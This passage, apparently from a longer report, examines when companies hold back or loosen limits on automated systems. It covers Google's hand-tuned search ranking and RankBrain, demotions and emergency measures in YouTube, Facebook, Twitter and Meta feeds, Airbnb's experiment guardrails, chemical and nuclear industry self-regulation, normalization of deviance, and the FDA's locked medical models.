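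Whether loosening limits on automation counts as success or erosion depends on which limit the company drops. When Microsoft stopped waiting for approval in 2018, it kept measuring results and automatically removing bad indexes, which catches more of them than a quick look by a busy administrator would. That seems like success. Removing the customer's off switch is different, because the customer may know about a month-end report that the 72-hour test misses. The off switch is easy for Microsoft to keep, and it covers the cases where the automatic test is weak.

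A current failure rate would help outsiders judge the service, but it could also mislead them. If the share of removed indexes fell from 11% to 2%, the recommendations might have improved, or the test might have become worse at detecting slow queries. Microsoft could find out which by occasionally building a known bad index on a copy of a database and checking that the service removes it.

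## When have search and social media companies held back machine-learned ranking?

Engineers cannot measure the quality of search results directly, as they can the speed of a database query. Ranking systems therefore rely on substitutes, such as clicks, watch time, or paid raters' scores. A model trained on clicks also affects later clicks, because people mostly click what it puts near the top. Google was wary of learned ranking for years. Social media companies adopted it early and limited it later, usually around an election or after public criticism.

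### Google's hand-tuned formula

In May 2008 the entrepreneur Anand Rajaraman published an account of a conversation with Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. *Machines versus humans at Google* (glinden, 2008) quotes it at length. Google's engineers hand-tuned a formula that ranked pages by combining about 200 signals, such as the number of links to a page. Google had also trained a model to rank pages, and according to Norvig it did as well as the formula on Google's own quality measures, and sometimes better. Users still got the formula's results. According to the summary in KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008), Google ran the model in parallel but did not fully trust it.

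Norvig suggested two reasons. One was hubris, since the engineers who had built the formula believed they could beat a learned model. The other was their fear that a learned model would be more likely than a hand-built formula to make catastrophic errors on searches unlike its training data.

Engineers who tuned ranking by hand worked from individual failures. glinden (2007) quotes a news report about Amit Singhal, who led search ranking, and his team. A search for "French Revolution" had returned pages about that year's French presidential election, so the team gave more weight to pages containing the exact phrase. When a search for "teak patio Palo Alto" didn't find a local shop called the Teak Patio, they wrote a new formula for hometown shops.

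The fear of rare catastrophes was reasonable, because ordinary tests tend to miss them. Google has since described test sets of about 15,000 queries. Suppose a model fails badly on one query in 100,000. A random test set of that size has only about a 14% chance of containing such a query, but across a billion daily searches the model would produce 10,000 terrible pages of results.

*Why Robustness Is Key to Deploying AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists web search among the best uses for continually updated models because no single decision is high-stakes. That is true of most searches, but in 2016 people noticed that Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen" came from a neo-Nazi site, and Google had to change its ranking. Most of Google's signals were hand-built at the time, so hand-built ranking could fail badly too. Its advantage, if any, was that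 engineers could find the cause of a failure.

### A click loop inside the hand-built system

Clicks were already affecting Google's results when its engineers turned down the learned formula. Since about 2005, a component called Navboost has recorded which results people click for each query and used those counts in ranking. Pandu Nayak, who ran search quality, confirmed in testimony for the US government's antitrust case against Google that Navboost stores 13 months of clicks (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, said that it wasn't machine learning and was "just a big table", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks*.

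Engineers can inspect a table more easily than a neural network, but a table can also reinforce its own mistakes. One early Google signal compared how often people clicked a link with how often Google showed it. Suppose two pages are equally good, and people click the first result 30% of the time and the second 15%. The signal then rates whichever page is on top as twice as good, which keeps it on top. One simple correction is to divide each page's click rate by the usual rate for its position, which gives both pages a score of 1. Google found this bias, and one of its engineers developed a version that accounts for position, according to notes in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025).

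Google also kept clicks from becoming the objective. In 2008, Google based changes to the formula on raters' scores rather than clicks, according to The Noisy Channel's *How Google Measures Search Quality* (2008). Google still uses about 16,000 raters, as *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak* reports from the trial. According to an internal presentation described in the same article, click-bait and pornography would rise and official pages would fall if Google simply showed what people want to click.

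Relying on raters can leave ranking problems undetected, and the presentation gives an example. Google had learned from clicks that it was ranking veterinarians' pages too low for searches beginning with "dr". Raters alone would probably never have found the problem, because the set of 15,000 rated queries contained a couple of relevant cases, while the click records contained about a million.

In 2017 Google cut the click history Navboost used from 18 months to 13 to reduce the amount of data it processed, not to hold back its ranking. Google first tested the change with raters and live users and found no meaningful loss of quality.

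### RankBrain and Singhal's departure

Singhal was the best-known defender of hand-built ranking. Edmond Lau, a former member of the search team, said Singhal had a philosophical bias against machine learning, according to a Wired article reprinted by business.mega.mu as *AI Is Transforming Google Search. The Rest of the Web Is Next* (2016). Lau gave practical reasons for this bias, saying that engineers find it hard to explain why a learned model ranks one result above another and hard to make the model give one signal more weight.

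Singhal nevertheless approved RankBrain, Google's first deep-learning system for ranking, which the company began to introduce in early 2015. Google had tested RankBrain against its own engineers at predicting which pages would rank highest. RankBrain was right 80% of the time and the engineers 70%, though the test measured agreement with Google's ranking rather than user satisfaction. RankBrain helped most with the roughly 15% of daily queries that were new to Google. Norvig's colleagues had expected a learned model to fail on similarly unfamiliar searches.

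Singhal retired in February 2016, and John Giannandrea, who had led Google's work on machine learning, replaced him. The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* presented the appointment as a sign of Google's plans for AI in search. Singhal's departure may have led Google to loosen its limit on machine-learned ranking faster, but the company had begun doing so a year earlier, while he was still in charge.

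Google staff kept making the earlier argument, but in a weaker form. Gary Illyes said in 2017 that he didn't expect machine learning to take over most of the ranking, because it was too hard to debug (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google*, 2017). His colleague John Mueller said in 2020 that a suitable use of machine learning must leave room for debugging and critical corrections (Search Engine Roundtable, *Not All Google Search Algorithms Are Suitable For Machine Learning*).

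Competition gave Google a reason to loosen its limits on machine-learned ranking further. Willison (2024) quotes a 2018 email in which Lehman warned colleagues that an outside company, even a startup, might build a deep-learning system that beat Google on relevance. This had already happened to Google's translation team. In 2019 Google added DeepRank, which uses the language model BERT. Nayak testified that a larger model called MUM had contributed to about 90 launches in one year.

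### How much of the limit survived?

By the time of the trial, Google's ranking worked in stages, and deep learning did most of its work near the end.

| Stage | Pages remaining | What does the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | Tens of thousands | The index, plus some pages found by a learned model, RankEmbed |
| Core ranking | Several hundred | Mostly hand-built signals, including Navboost |
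| Adjustment | The same pages, in a new order | RankBrain, for the top 20 or 30, and DeepRank |

RankBrain has limited control over rankings, since it can't promote a page from 200th place. It takes too much computation to run on hundreds of results, which explains the limit at least as well as caution does.

Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, report Nayak's testimony that Google deliberately doesn't hand over the whole ranking to large models, and that doing so would be risky for anyone. Google uses the models' outputs as additional ranking signals and balances them against the others.

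The hand-built part has a form that makes debugging easier. A top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw measurements:

signal = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + …

With base-2 logarithms and w₁ = 3, doubling x₁ adds 3 points, whatever the other measurements are. Engineers can look at a table of every result's score on every signal and see which signal put a bad page on top. In a deep network, the effect of one input depends on all the others, so nobody can read off its contribution from such a table.

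The Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim said in 2025 that almost every signal except RankBrain and DeepRank is still "hand-crafted", so that Google knows what to fix when something breaks. He thought this gave Google a big advantage over Microsoft's Bing, which relied on complex learned functions that were hard to repair. But he used "hand-crafted" loosely, as the notes of his remarks show in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). For most signals, Google fits a curve to data that include clicks and raters' labels, which is a simple kind of machine learning. Engineers then plot the curve and adjust its thresholds. Kim was speaking to Google's lawyers and their expert, and argued that rivals could easily copy these signals if they got Google's data, so he had a reason to emphasize the human labour in them.

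Google's own raters scored its results three to four points higher than Bing's. That fits Kim's account, but the Justice Department said Google received 16 times as much data as its closest rival, which could also explain the gap.

The original rule, that people must build and understand the ranking functions, ended in 2015. A weaker rule, that no deep-learning model ranks the results alone, has lasted at least a decade longer. In 2026 Nikola Todorovic, an engineering director at Google Search, said that the company's AI-written summaries are still built on "old school" retrieval and ranking, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares Insight On Black Box AI Models In Search*. The weaker rule may not last, because by January 2025 Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with language models in a larger role.

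Google also held back a chatbot-like form of search until it came under pressure from a rival. Its head of search, Prabhakar Raghavan, testified that releasing the technology earlier would not have been responsible, because of errors and toxic output. The Justice Department argued that Google was protecting its monopoly. Google declared an internal "code red" in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Microsoft put a relative of ChatGPT into Bing in February 2023, and Google released its own chatbot, Bard, the next month. The quick release shows that the technology was nearly ready, which is consistent with both explanations.

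### How recommenders learn from engagement

Social media feeds usually rank posts in two steps. One model narrows millions of posts or videos to a few hundred. Another predicts how likely the user is to click, like, comment on or share each one. A formula then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The system shows the highest-scoring posts first, records what people do, and trains on those records. YouTube's version, which Zhao and colleagues described in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), also predicts satisfaction from likes and ratings, and engineers tune its weights by hand.

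The weights given to predicted reactions can affect a ranking as much as the model that predicts them. Merrill and Oremus reported in *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (2021) that from 2017 Facebook counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Suppose that 10% of users will like post A and 1% will react angrily, while 2% will like post B and 6% will react angrily. If these were the only signals, equal weights would put A first, by 11 points to 8, while Facebook's weights would put B first, by 32 to 15.

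| Weight on an angry reaction | Score of post A | Score of post B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Post B ranks higher under the old weight, although fewer people respond to it. Facebook lowered the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, with no drop in activity. These are the company's own figures, but they come from leaked internal documents that weren't written to reassure the public.

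Models retrain far more often than people change the weights. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He and colleagues, 2014) found that training an advertising model daily instead of weekly cut its prediction error by about 1%. *Monolith* (Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a ByteDance system that updates the live model with new user behaviour within minutes. Each retrained model learns partly from reactions to the previous model's choices, as in the worked example on watch time. In the cases that follow, companies left this retraining running but changed the weights, filtered the output, or made sharing harder.

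### YouTube's borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as videos promoting miracle cures or a flat Earth. It estimated that these videos made up less than 1% of those on the site. Journalists and politicians had been criticizing its recommendations, but no law required the change. Up to nine outside evaluators rated each sample video, and YouTube trained a classifier on their ratings. The recommender then demoted the videos the classifier flagged. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still search for them or subscribe to the channels.

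YouTube reported in December 2019 that, after more than 30 changes, Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos when they were recommended from channels the viewers didn't subscribe to. This figure comes only from YouTube, and outsiders can't check which videos the company counted.

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) tested the change from outside YouTube in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*. They collected about 8 million recommendations over 15 months, starting from more than a thousand popular news and information channels, and used their own classifier to identify conspiracy videos. The share of recommendations that led to conspiracy videos fell steeply until the late spring of 2019, then partly recovered, ending about 40% below its level at the announcement. The two figures are compatible because one measures viewing time and the other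 counts recommendations. The partial recovery suggests that a demotion can weaken without an announced reversal, perhaps because uploaders adapt. The researchers collected recommendations without logging in, so the study can't show what YouTube recommended to people who already watched conspiracy videos.

The effect also reached other sites. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2021) found that links to the demoted conspiracy videos became steadily less common on Twitter and Reddit after the announcement. However, sharing of videos from a broader set of conspiracy-oriented channels rose on Reddit, so some of the audience probably found similar material elsewhere.

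Cristos Goodrow, who led YouTube's recommendation work, wrote in 2021 that watch time rose 0.5% over two and a half months when the company demoted tabloid-style videos. If that is right, YouTube gives up little by keeping this kind of limit, which is therefore little evidence of whether it would keep one that substantially reduced watch time.

### Facebook's emergency measures in 2020

Facebook prepared a set of "break glass" measures for the 2020 US election, to use if unrest or false claims spread. After the vote on 3 November, it gave more weight to an internal score of news publishers' quality. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reported that mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but Guy Rosen, an executive, said the company had never planned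 to make it permanent. Facebook relaxed many of the measures over the following weeks and reinstated some when a crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, But Do They?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) used data on how many people saw links to different news sites. They found that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by at least 24% while the measures were in force. The researchers had no connection to Facebook, but their data came from the company. They compared periods before and after the change, so a shift in the news itself could account for part of the drop. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook During the U.S. 2020 Election*, González-Bailón and colleagues (2024) traced about a billion reshared posts and also found steep falls in misinformation during the periods of heaviest moderation.

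Bagchi and colleagues also wanted to correct the reading of a well-known experiment. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the learned ranking with a newest-first feed for some of about 23,000 consenting users. Over three months, the newest-first group saw 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, so the learned ranking appeared to reduce exposure to such content. But the emergency measures were in force for about half of the experiment and had reduced misinformation in the comparison group's feed. As a rough correction, if the usual feed would have contained 1/0.76, or about 1.32, times as much misinformation as the comparison group's feed, the newest-first group's 1.69 times is only 28% more than usual. The two studies define misinformation differently, and the measures may have affected both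 groups, so the true figure could be quite different.

The experiment also provides a rare estimate of how much switching off learned ranking reduces time spent on Facebook. People with the ordinary feed spent 73% more time there than the average US user, while those with the newest-first feed spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the ordinary-feed group. A company that sells advertising by the view is unlikely to accept such a reduction for long.

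Roose and colleagues describe a trial in which Facebook used a model to predict which posts users would consider "bad for the world" and demoted those posts. This reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook slightly less often. Managers approved a weaker version that didn't reduce how often people opened Facebook.

### Twitter's sharing prompt

Twitter slowed its users down instead of changing its ranking model. From 20 October 2020, anyone who tried to retweet a post first saw a box inviting them to add a comment. Twitter also stopped using likes from the people a user follows as a reason to recommend posts to that user. Both changes affected what the ranking system could learn, since shares and likes are among its signals.

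According to Twitter, retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets, which include a comment, rose by 26%. The two combined fell by 20%. But 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word of agreement, and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. Twitter removed the prompt in mid-December, about eight weeks after introducing it.

Ershov and Morales (2024) independently studied the prompt's effect on posts by US news outlets in *Sharing News Left and Right*. They found that sharing fell, as did visits to the outlets' websites. Sharing fell significantly more for left-leaning outlets than for right-leaning ones, an apparently unintended effect. The prompt was a rate limit that treated every post alike, but people responded to it differently, which changed the mix of news.

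Twitter had announced both changes as temporary, so removing them broke no promise. It wanted to regain the sharing it had lost, and it could easily justify the removal because the prompt hadn't produced the thoughtful comments it was supposed to encourage.

### Meta's retreat from politics, and return

Facebook's longest-lasting limit of this kind began in February 2021, when the company started showing some users less political content, first in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia and then in the United States. It said users had asked for this. The company, which became Meta later that year, gave less weight to predictions that someone would comment on or share a political post, and more to surveys about what people found valuable. In 2022 it extended the change worldwide. In February 2024 Instagram and Threads, two other Meta services, stopped recommending political posts from accounts users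 didn't follow, unless those users opted in.

In 2021, Meta said political content made up about 6% of what people saw on Facebook, and it later said the share was less than 3%. Both figures come only from the company and depend on its definition of "political".

When Meta reduced the visibility of political content, much of the good journalism on politics lost views along with the bad. Citing internal documents, Horwitz, Hagey and Glazer (2023) report in *Facebook Wanted Out of Politics. It Was Messier Than Anyone Expected* that publishers Meta considered high-quality lost more views than outlets that users trusted less, and that complaints about misinformation rose.

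On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would bring political content back with "a more personalized approach". Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, called the old method blunt. Meta had limited political content for almost four years, much longer than Twitter kept its prompt. It dropped the limit two weeks before the inauguration of President Trump, whose party had long accused the company of suppressing conservatives. The policy's faults and the change of government could each explain the timing, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which did.

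### Did the limits remove useful content?

The companies' strongest argument for loosening these limits is that even an accurate classifier can demote more harmless videos than harmful ones. Suppose that 1% of videos are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 videos, it demotes 90 harmful ones and 99 harmless ones, even though it classifies about 99% of all videos correctly. A company can raise the threshold to spare harmless videos, but the classifier will then miss more of the harmful ones.

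Kaplan used a similar argument in January 2025. He estimated that one or two of every ten removals Meta had made a month earlier might have been mistakes, and said that Meta would also stop most demotions based on predicted violations. His estimate covers only removals, so we can't use it to judge how many demotions were wrong. In May 2025 Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while bullying and graphic violence had become slightly more common. These figures also come only from the company, but they include an unfavorable result, which makes them a little more believable.

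Twitter had better evidence for one of its reversals. When it stopped recommending posts that users' contacts had liked, it found no statistically significant change in misinformation, and people discovered fewer new accounts and conversations. Dropping the limit therefore made sense. Facebook had a weaker case for dropping its emergency measures, because misinformation had fallen while they were in force.

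### Airbnb's guardrails

Most internet companies test a change on some of their users before releasing it to all of them. Such a test can prevent a harmful release only if a bad result can stop the change. Airbnb is one of the few companies that have published figures on how often this happens. According to *Designing Experimentation Guardrails* (Xifara, 2021), its teams must report each experiment's effect on a few important measures, such as revenue, as well as on the one they want to improve. If the estimated harm to any of these measures exceeds a threshold, the team can't release the change without a wider review.

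The system flags about 25 experiments a month. After discussion, people let 80% of them go ahead and stop the other 20%, which keeps about five changes a month, or roughly 60 a year, from reaching users.

That isn't necessarily a sign of weakness. Airbnb requires each experiment to be large enough that its standard error, the usual size of a chance deviation, is at most 0.8t. At that limit, the probabilities for a single measure are as follows.

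| True effect on the measure | Chance of a flag |
| --- | --- |
| None | 11% |
| A loss of t | 50% |
| A loss of 2t | 89% |

A gate that checks several measures will flag harmless changes fairly often, so a good review should approve many of the flagged changes. Airbnb also flags some smaller losses if they are statistically significant. The published figures don't include how many of the changes that went ahead were harmful, which would be the better test of the review.

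This kind of gate protects whatever the company decides to measure. In 2020 Facebook's staff proposed to stop boosting posts that the model predicted would spread through long chains of sharing. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) quotes an internal memo saying that Mark Zuckerberg would not apply the change broadly if it materially reduced the company's measure of "meaningful social interactions". Facebook applied the change only to political and health content. Its gate worked much like Airbnb's, but because it protected engagement, it kept a limit on the ranking model from taking full effect.

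## What drove these limits, and what makes a limit last?

Facebook kept a gate that protected engagement and dropped measures that had reduced misinformation. Limits may last when they serve whoever can lift them, but one company is weak evidence for a general rule. The table compares Facebook with the other cases and adds medical AI, where a regulator backs the limit. The last column gives the results of the three tests of whether a limit held.

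| Limit | What prompted it | Who bears the harm | Cost of the limit | Enforced by | Who could lift it | Applied / worked / lasted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-15: gain limits, off switch | Danger of instability | Pilot | Some performance | Code and pilot | NASA, pilot | Yes / no / untested |
| SLS rocket: bounds on AAC | Crew safety, earlier losses | Crew, NASA | Some performance | Code | NASA | Yes / partly / untested |
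| Knight: position limit | Law, self-protection | Knight's owners | Interrupted trades | Staff | Knight | Partly / no / untested |
| British trading firms: order limits | Law, other firms' losses | Firm, market | Small delays | Code | Firm, under supervision | Mostly / unclear / yes |
| IEX: trading delay | Demand from slower investors | Slower investors | Fast traders' business | Code and cable | IEX | Yes / unclear / yes |
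| NYSE American: trading delay | Same | Same | Trading volume | Code | NYSE American | Yes / unclear / no |
| Microsoft: trial of new indexes | Unreliable estimates | Customers | Computing time | Code | Microsoft | Yes / mostly / untested |
| AWS: freeze on DNS automation | Outage | Customers | Manual work | Staff | AWS | Yes / untested / unclear |
| Cloudflare: staged configuration | Outages | Customers | Slower updates | Code | Cloudflare | Late / untested / too early |
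| Google: no learned ranking formula | Fear of rare disasters, pride | Searchers, Google | Some relevance | Managers | Google | Yes / unclear / until 2015 |
| YouTube: demotion of borderline videos | Public criticism | Viewers, public | Little watch time | Code | YouTube | Yes / partly / unclear |
| Facebook: emergency measures | Election | Public | Unclear | Managers | Facebook | Yes / yes / no |
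| Twitter: sharing prompt | Election | Public | A fifth of sharing | Code | Twitter | Yes / partly / no |
| Meta: fewer political posts | Users' complaints | Public, publishers | Political traffic | Code | Meta | Yes / partly / four years |
| Airbnb: experiment guardrails | Harmful releases | Airbnb | Delayed releases | Code, then staff | Airbnb | Yes / unclear / unclear |
| Medical AI: locked models | Law | Patients | Slower improvement | Regulator | FDA, Congress | Yes / unclear / yes |

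No limit clearly passes all three tests. Only three limits clearly stayed in place while someone would have gained from dropping them: the British firms' order limits, IEX's delay and the locked medical models. Regulators require the order limits and the locked models, and the delay is what IEX sells. These entries are judgments, and another reader could reasonably change several of them.

### Five explanations

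**The firm bears the harm.** A firm that would pay for the damage has a reason to keep a limit. Social media companies pass most of the harm from a bad feed on to the public, and they dropped three of the four limits in the table. Knight fits this explanation worst, because its owners bore most of the loss and it still had no automatic stop. Self-interest leads managers to guard only against failures they have imagined, and Knight's managers hadn't imagined this one. Also, the people who decide on a limit often aren't the shareholders who lose money when it is missing.

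**A limit is more likely to last when failures are fast and traceable.** Cloudflare and AWS traced their outages within hours and promised specific repairs soon after. Researchers still disagree about what Facebook's ranking did in 2020, so the company faced much less pressure to keep any particular measure. Google's rule against learned ranking fits this explanation worst, because its engineers held back when they expected a learned model's errors to be rare and hard to trace. Outsiders can't prove what caused an untraceable fault, so they can apply less pressure, but the engineers who would have to find it have more reason to worry. The explanation probably works better for limits that depend on outside pressure than for those engineers choose for their own convenience.

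**The limit is part of the system.** A limit in code applies every time, even when people are tired or in a hurry, whereas Facebook's managers could decide to end the emergency measures and Citigroup's trader could click past a warning. But whoever owns a system can rebuild it. NYSE American's delay applied to every order, and the exchange still removed it after two years. Putting a limit in code therefore helps much more with the first test than with the third. Code also applies a bad limit as reliably as a good one, as happened with the X-15's maximum gain in dense air.

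**The limit has few drawbacks for the company.** Twitter's prompt reduced sharing by a fifth, and the company removed it after eight weeks, while YouTube reported that watch time rose slightly when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Meta's limit on political posts fits this explanation least well. By Meta's figures, political posts were a small share of what people saw, so the limit can't have reduced traffic much, yet the company still dropped it. If the change of government explains the timing, the main drawback was political and appeared long after Meta had adopted the limit.

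**Rivals face the same limit.** This explanation fits the British trading firms, since a check that all of them must run puts none of them at a disadvantage. It fits IEX worst, because IEX has kept its delay since it opened while the largest US exchanges run without one. The delay appeals to investors who dislike trading against faster firms. IEX is still small, so a voluntary limit can survive as a niche product without changing the market around it.

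IEX and NYSE American are the most useful pair in the table because they used a delay of the same length in the same market, where most of their rivals had none. IEX built its business on the delay, while NYSE American belonged to a group that also ran fast exchanges and could give it up without losing much. The five explanations all help, but none of them separates the limits that lasted from those that didn't. A better guide may be whether somebody outside the team that runs the loop wants the limit and can cause problems for that team if it is removed. A supervisor has this role for order limits, as customers do for IEX. Sixteen cases are too few to establish this, but studies of voluntary regulation cover thousands of factories.

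### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls found that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of six codes and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. The codes required certain practices but didn't set the results firms had to reach. A firm had to keep reducing waste, for example, but chose its own target. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm graded its own progress once a year, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

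*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways a self-regulation programme can fail. Poor performers may join to improve their reputation (adverse selection). Members may make little effort after joining because nobody checks (moral hazard). Other firms may stay out and still benefit from the industry's better reputation (free riding).

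King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, looked for these effects in government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. So that large plants would not look worse just because of their size, they calculated the emissions expected from a plant of a given size in each branch of the industry and each year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

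Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, which is consistent with adverse selection, though they may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully at the start. They then improved more slowly than non-members, but this gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. The study is therefore much better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

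The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period, so many members could have published an impressive and accurate before-and-after figure. Only the comparison with non-members shows that membership added nothing. The same caution applies to YouTube's 70% reduction in viewing and to most other figures companies publish about their own limits.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated, in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. Both estimates rely on statistical corrections for the kind of firm that joins, so the exact sizes are uncertain.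 But the first explanation predicts this contrast, because an explosion destroys the firm's own plant and stops its production, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. The voluntary programme may have reduced only the failures that would hurt its own members.

Responsible Care is also fairly typical of voluntary programmes. *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2008), by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides, pooled results for more than 30,000 US firms and found that participants did no better overall than non-participants. Programmes in which firms monitored themselves did worst.

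By 2002 the chemical industry had responded to the criticism by replacing its old codes and adding a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry reply in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes tend to have a credible threat from regulators or campaigners, impartial checks (often by third parties), and a forum for changing the rules as the programme grows.

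### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the plants' shared risk that a serious accident at one could close all the others. INPO sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, calling this process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

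Shared risk wasn't enough by itself. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it came out with more authority. Its reports are confidential, but it can take its complaints to a company's board, and its ratings affect insurance costs. It can also turn to the NRC, which King and Lenox, borrowing Rees's phrase, call a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice disclosed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator.

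The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much depended on the regulator. In December 1985 INPO concluded that the operator's performance was still declining, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In March 1987 the NRC confirmed that control room operators had been sleeping on duty and that managers knew about it, according to an NRC official's Senate testimony (NRC, 1988). The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's warning about 15 months earlier hadn't fixed the problem.

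INPO also had two advantages that a trading firm or a website lacks. Utilities faced little competition at the time because government regulated their business, and safety saved them money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. It is hard to say how much of the industry's good record since 1979 is due to INPO and how much to the NRC's rules, better equipment or the utilities' own wish to avoid such costs.

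Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another said it hoped to join, and a third said it was too early to commit. The NRC plans to reduce its inspections, partly because the industry's own safety culture is so strong. If that culture depends on the regulator's presence, fewer inspections will weaken it. In 2010 a White House commission considered a similar institute for offshore oil, but its co-chairman wanted one only in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

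### How accepted deviations grow

Organizations can lose a limit without anyone deciding to remove it. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The designers expected the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters to come back undamaged. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one. Engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the seal had enough margin, and classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. More flights returned safely with damaged seals, and each one seemed to support that judgment, so engineers accepted more damage over time. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. In her account, most of the people involved followed the rules and believed they were being careful.

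Experience can mislead a team about whether a limit is needed. Suppose that ignoring a certain limit leads to disaster 2% of the time. A team that ignores it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no disaster (0.98^20). By then the limit will look like unnecessary bureaucracy, although the risk is still 2% each time.

Twitter measured what one of its limits achieved before dropping it, so loosening a limit isn't always deviance. The engineers in Vaughan's study, by contrast, learned mostly from flights they had launched for other reasons. A team that wants to relax a limit can avoid some deviance by comparing each change with a fixed standard instead of with its most recent practice. Medical regulators have made that comparison part of their rules.

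### Locked medical models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease. In 2019, the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* noted that the AI products the agency had cleared were typically "locked". A locked model always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. In this report's terms, locking is a freeze that starts before the first sale.

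Makers of medical AI lock their models mainly because of how the FDA approves devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission, so a model that retrained itself every night could need one after each update. Slow feedback may be another reason. Hospitals often take weeks to learn whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, so a diagnostic model has little reliable new data to learn from each night.

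In December 2022 Congress created a way for the FDA to approve device changes in advance, the *predetermined change control plan*. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, describes how it will develop and test each one (with the scores a new version must reach), and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan together with the device, the maker can release any update that follows it without asking again. The list is a form of bounded authority, and the tests are a release gate. A plan may cover updates that software makes automatically, so the rules could permit a true automated optimization loop.

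Healthcare Dive describes the FDA's example of a monitor that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. Under a plan, the maker could retrain the model to give fewer false alarms while catching at least as many real emergencies. The maker could not train it to predict instability before it begins, because that would be a new function. A program that helps family doctors judge skin lesions could start accepting pictures from more types of camera, but the maker would have to file a new application before offering the program directly to patients.

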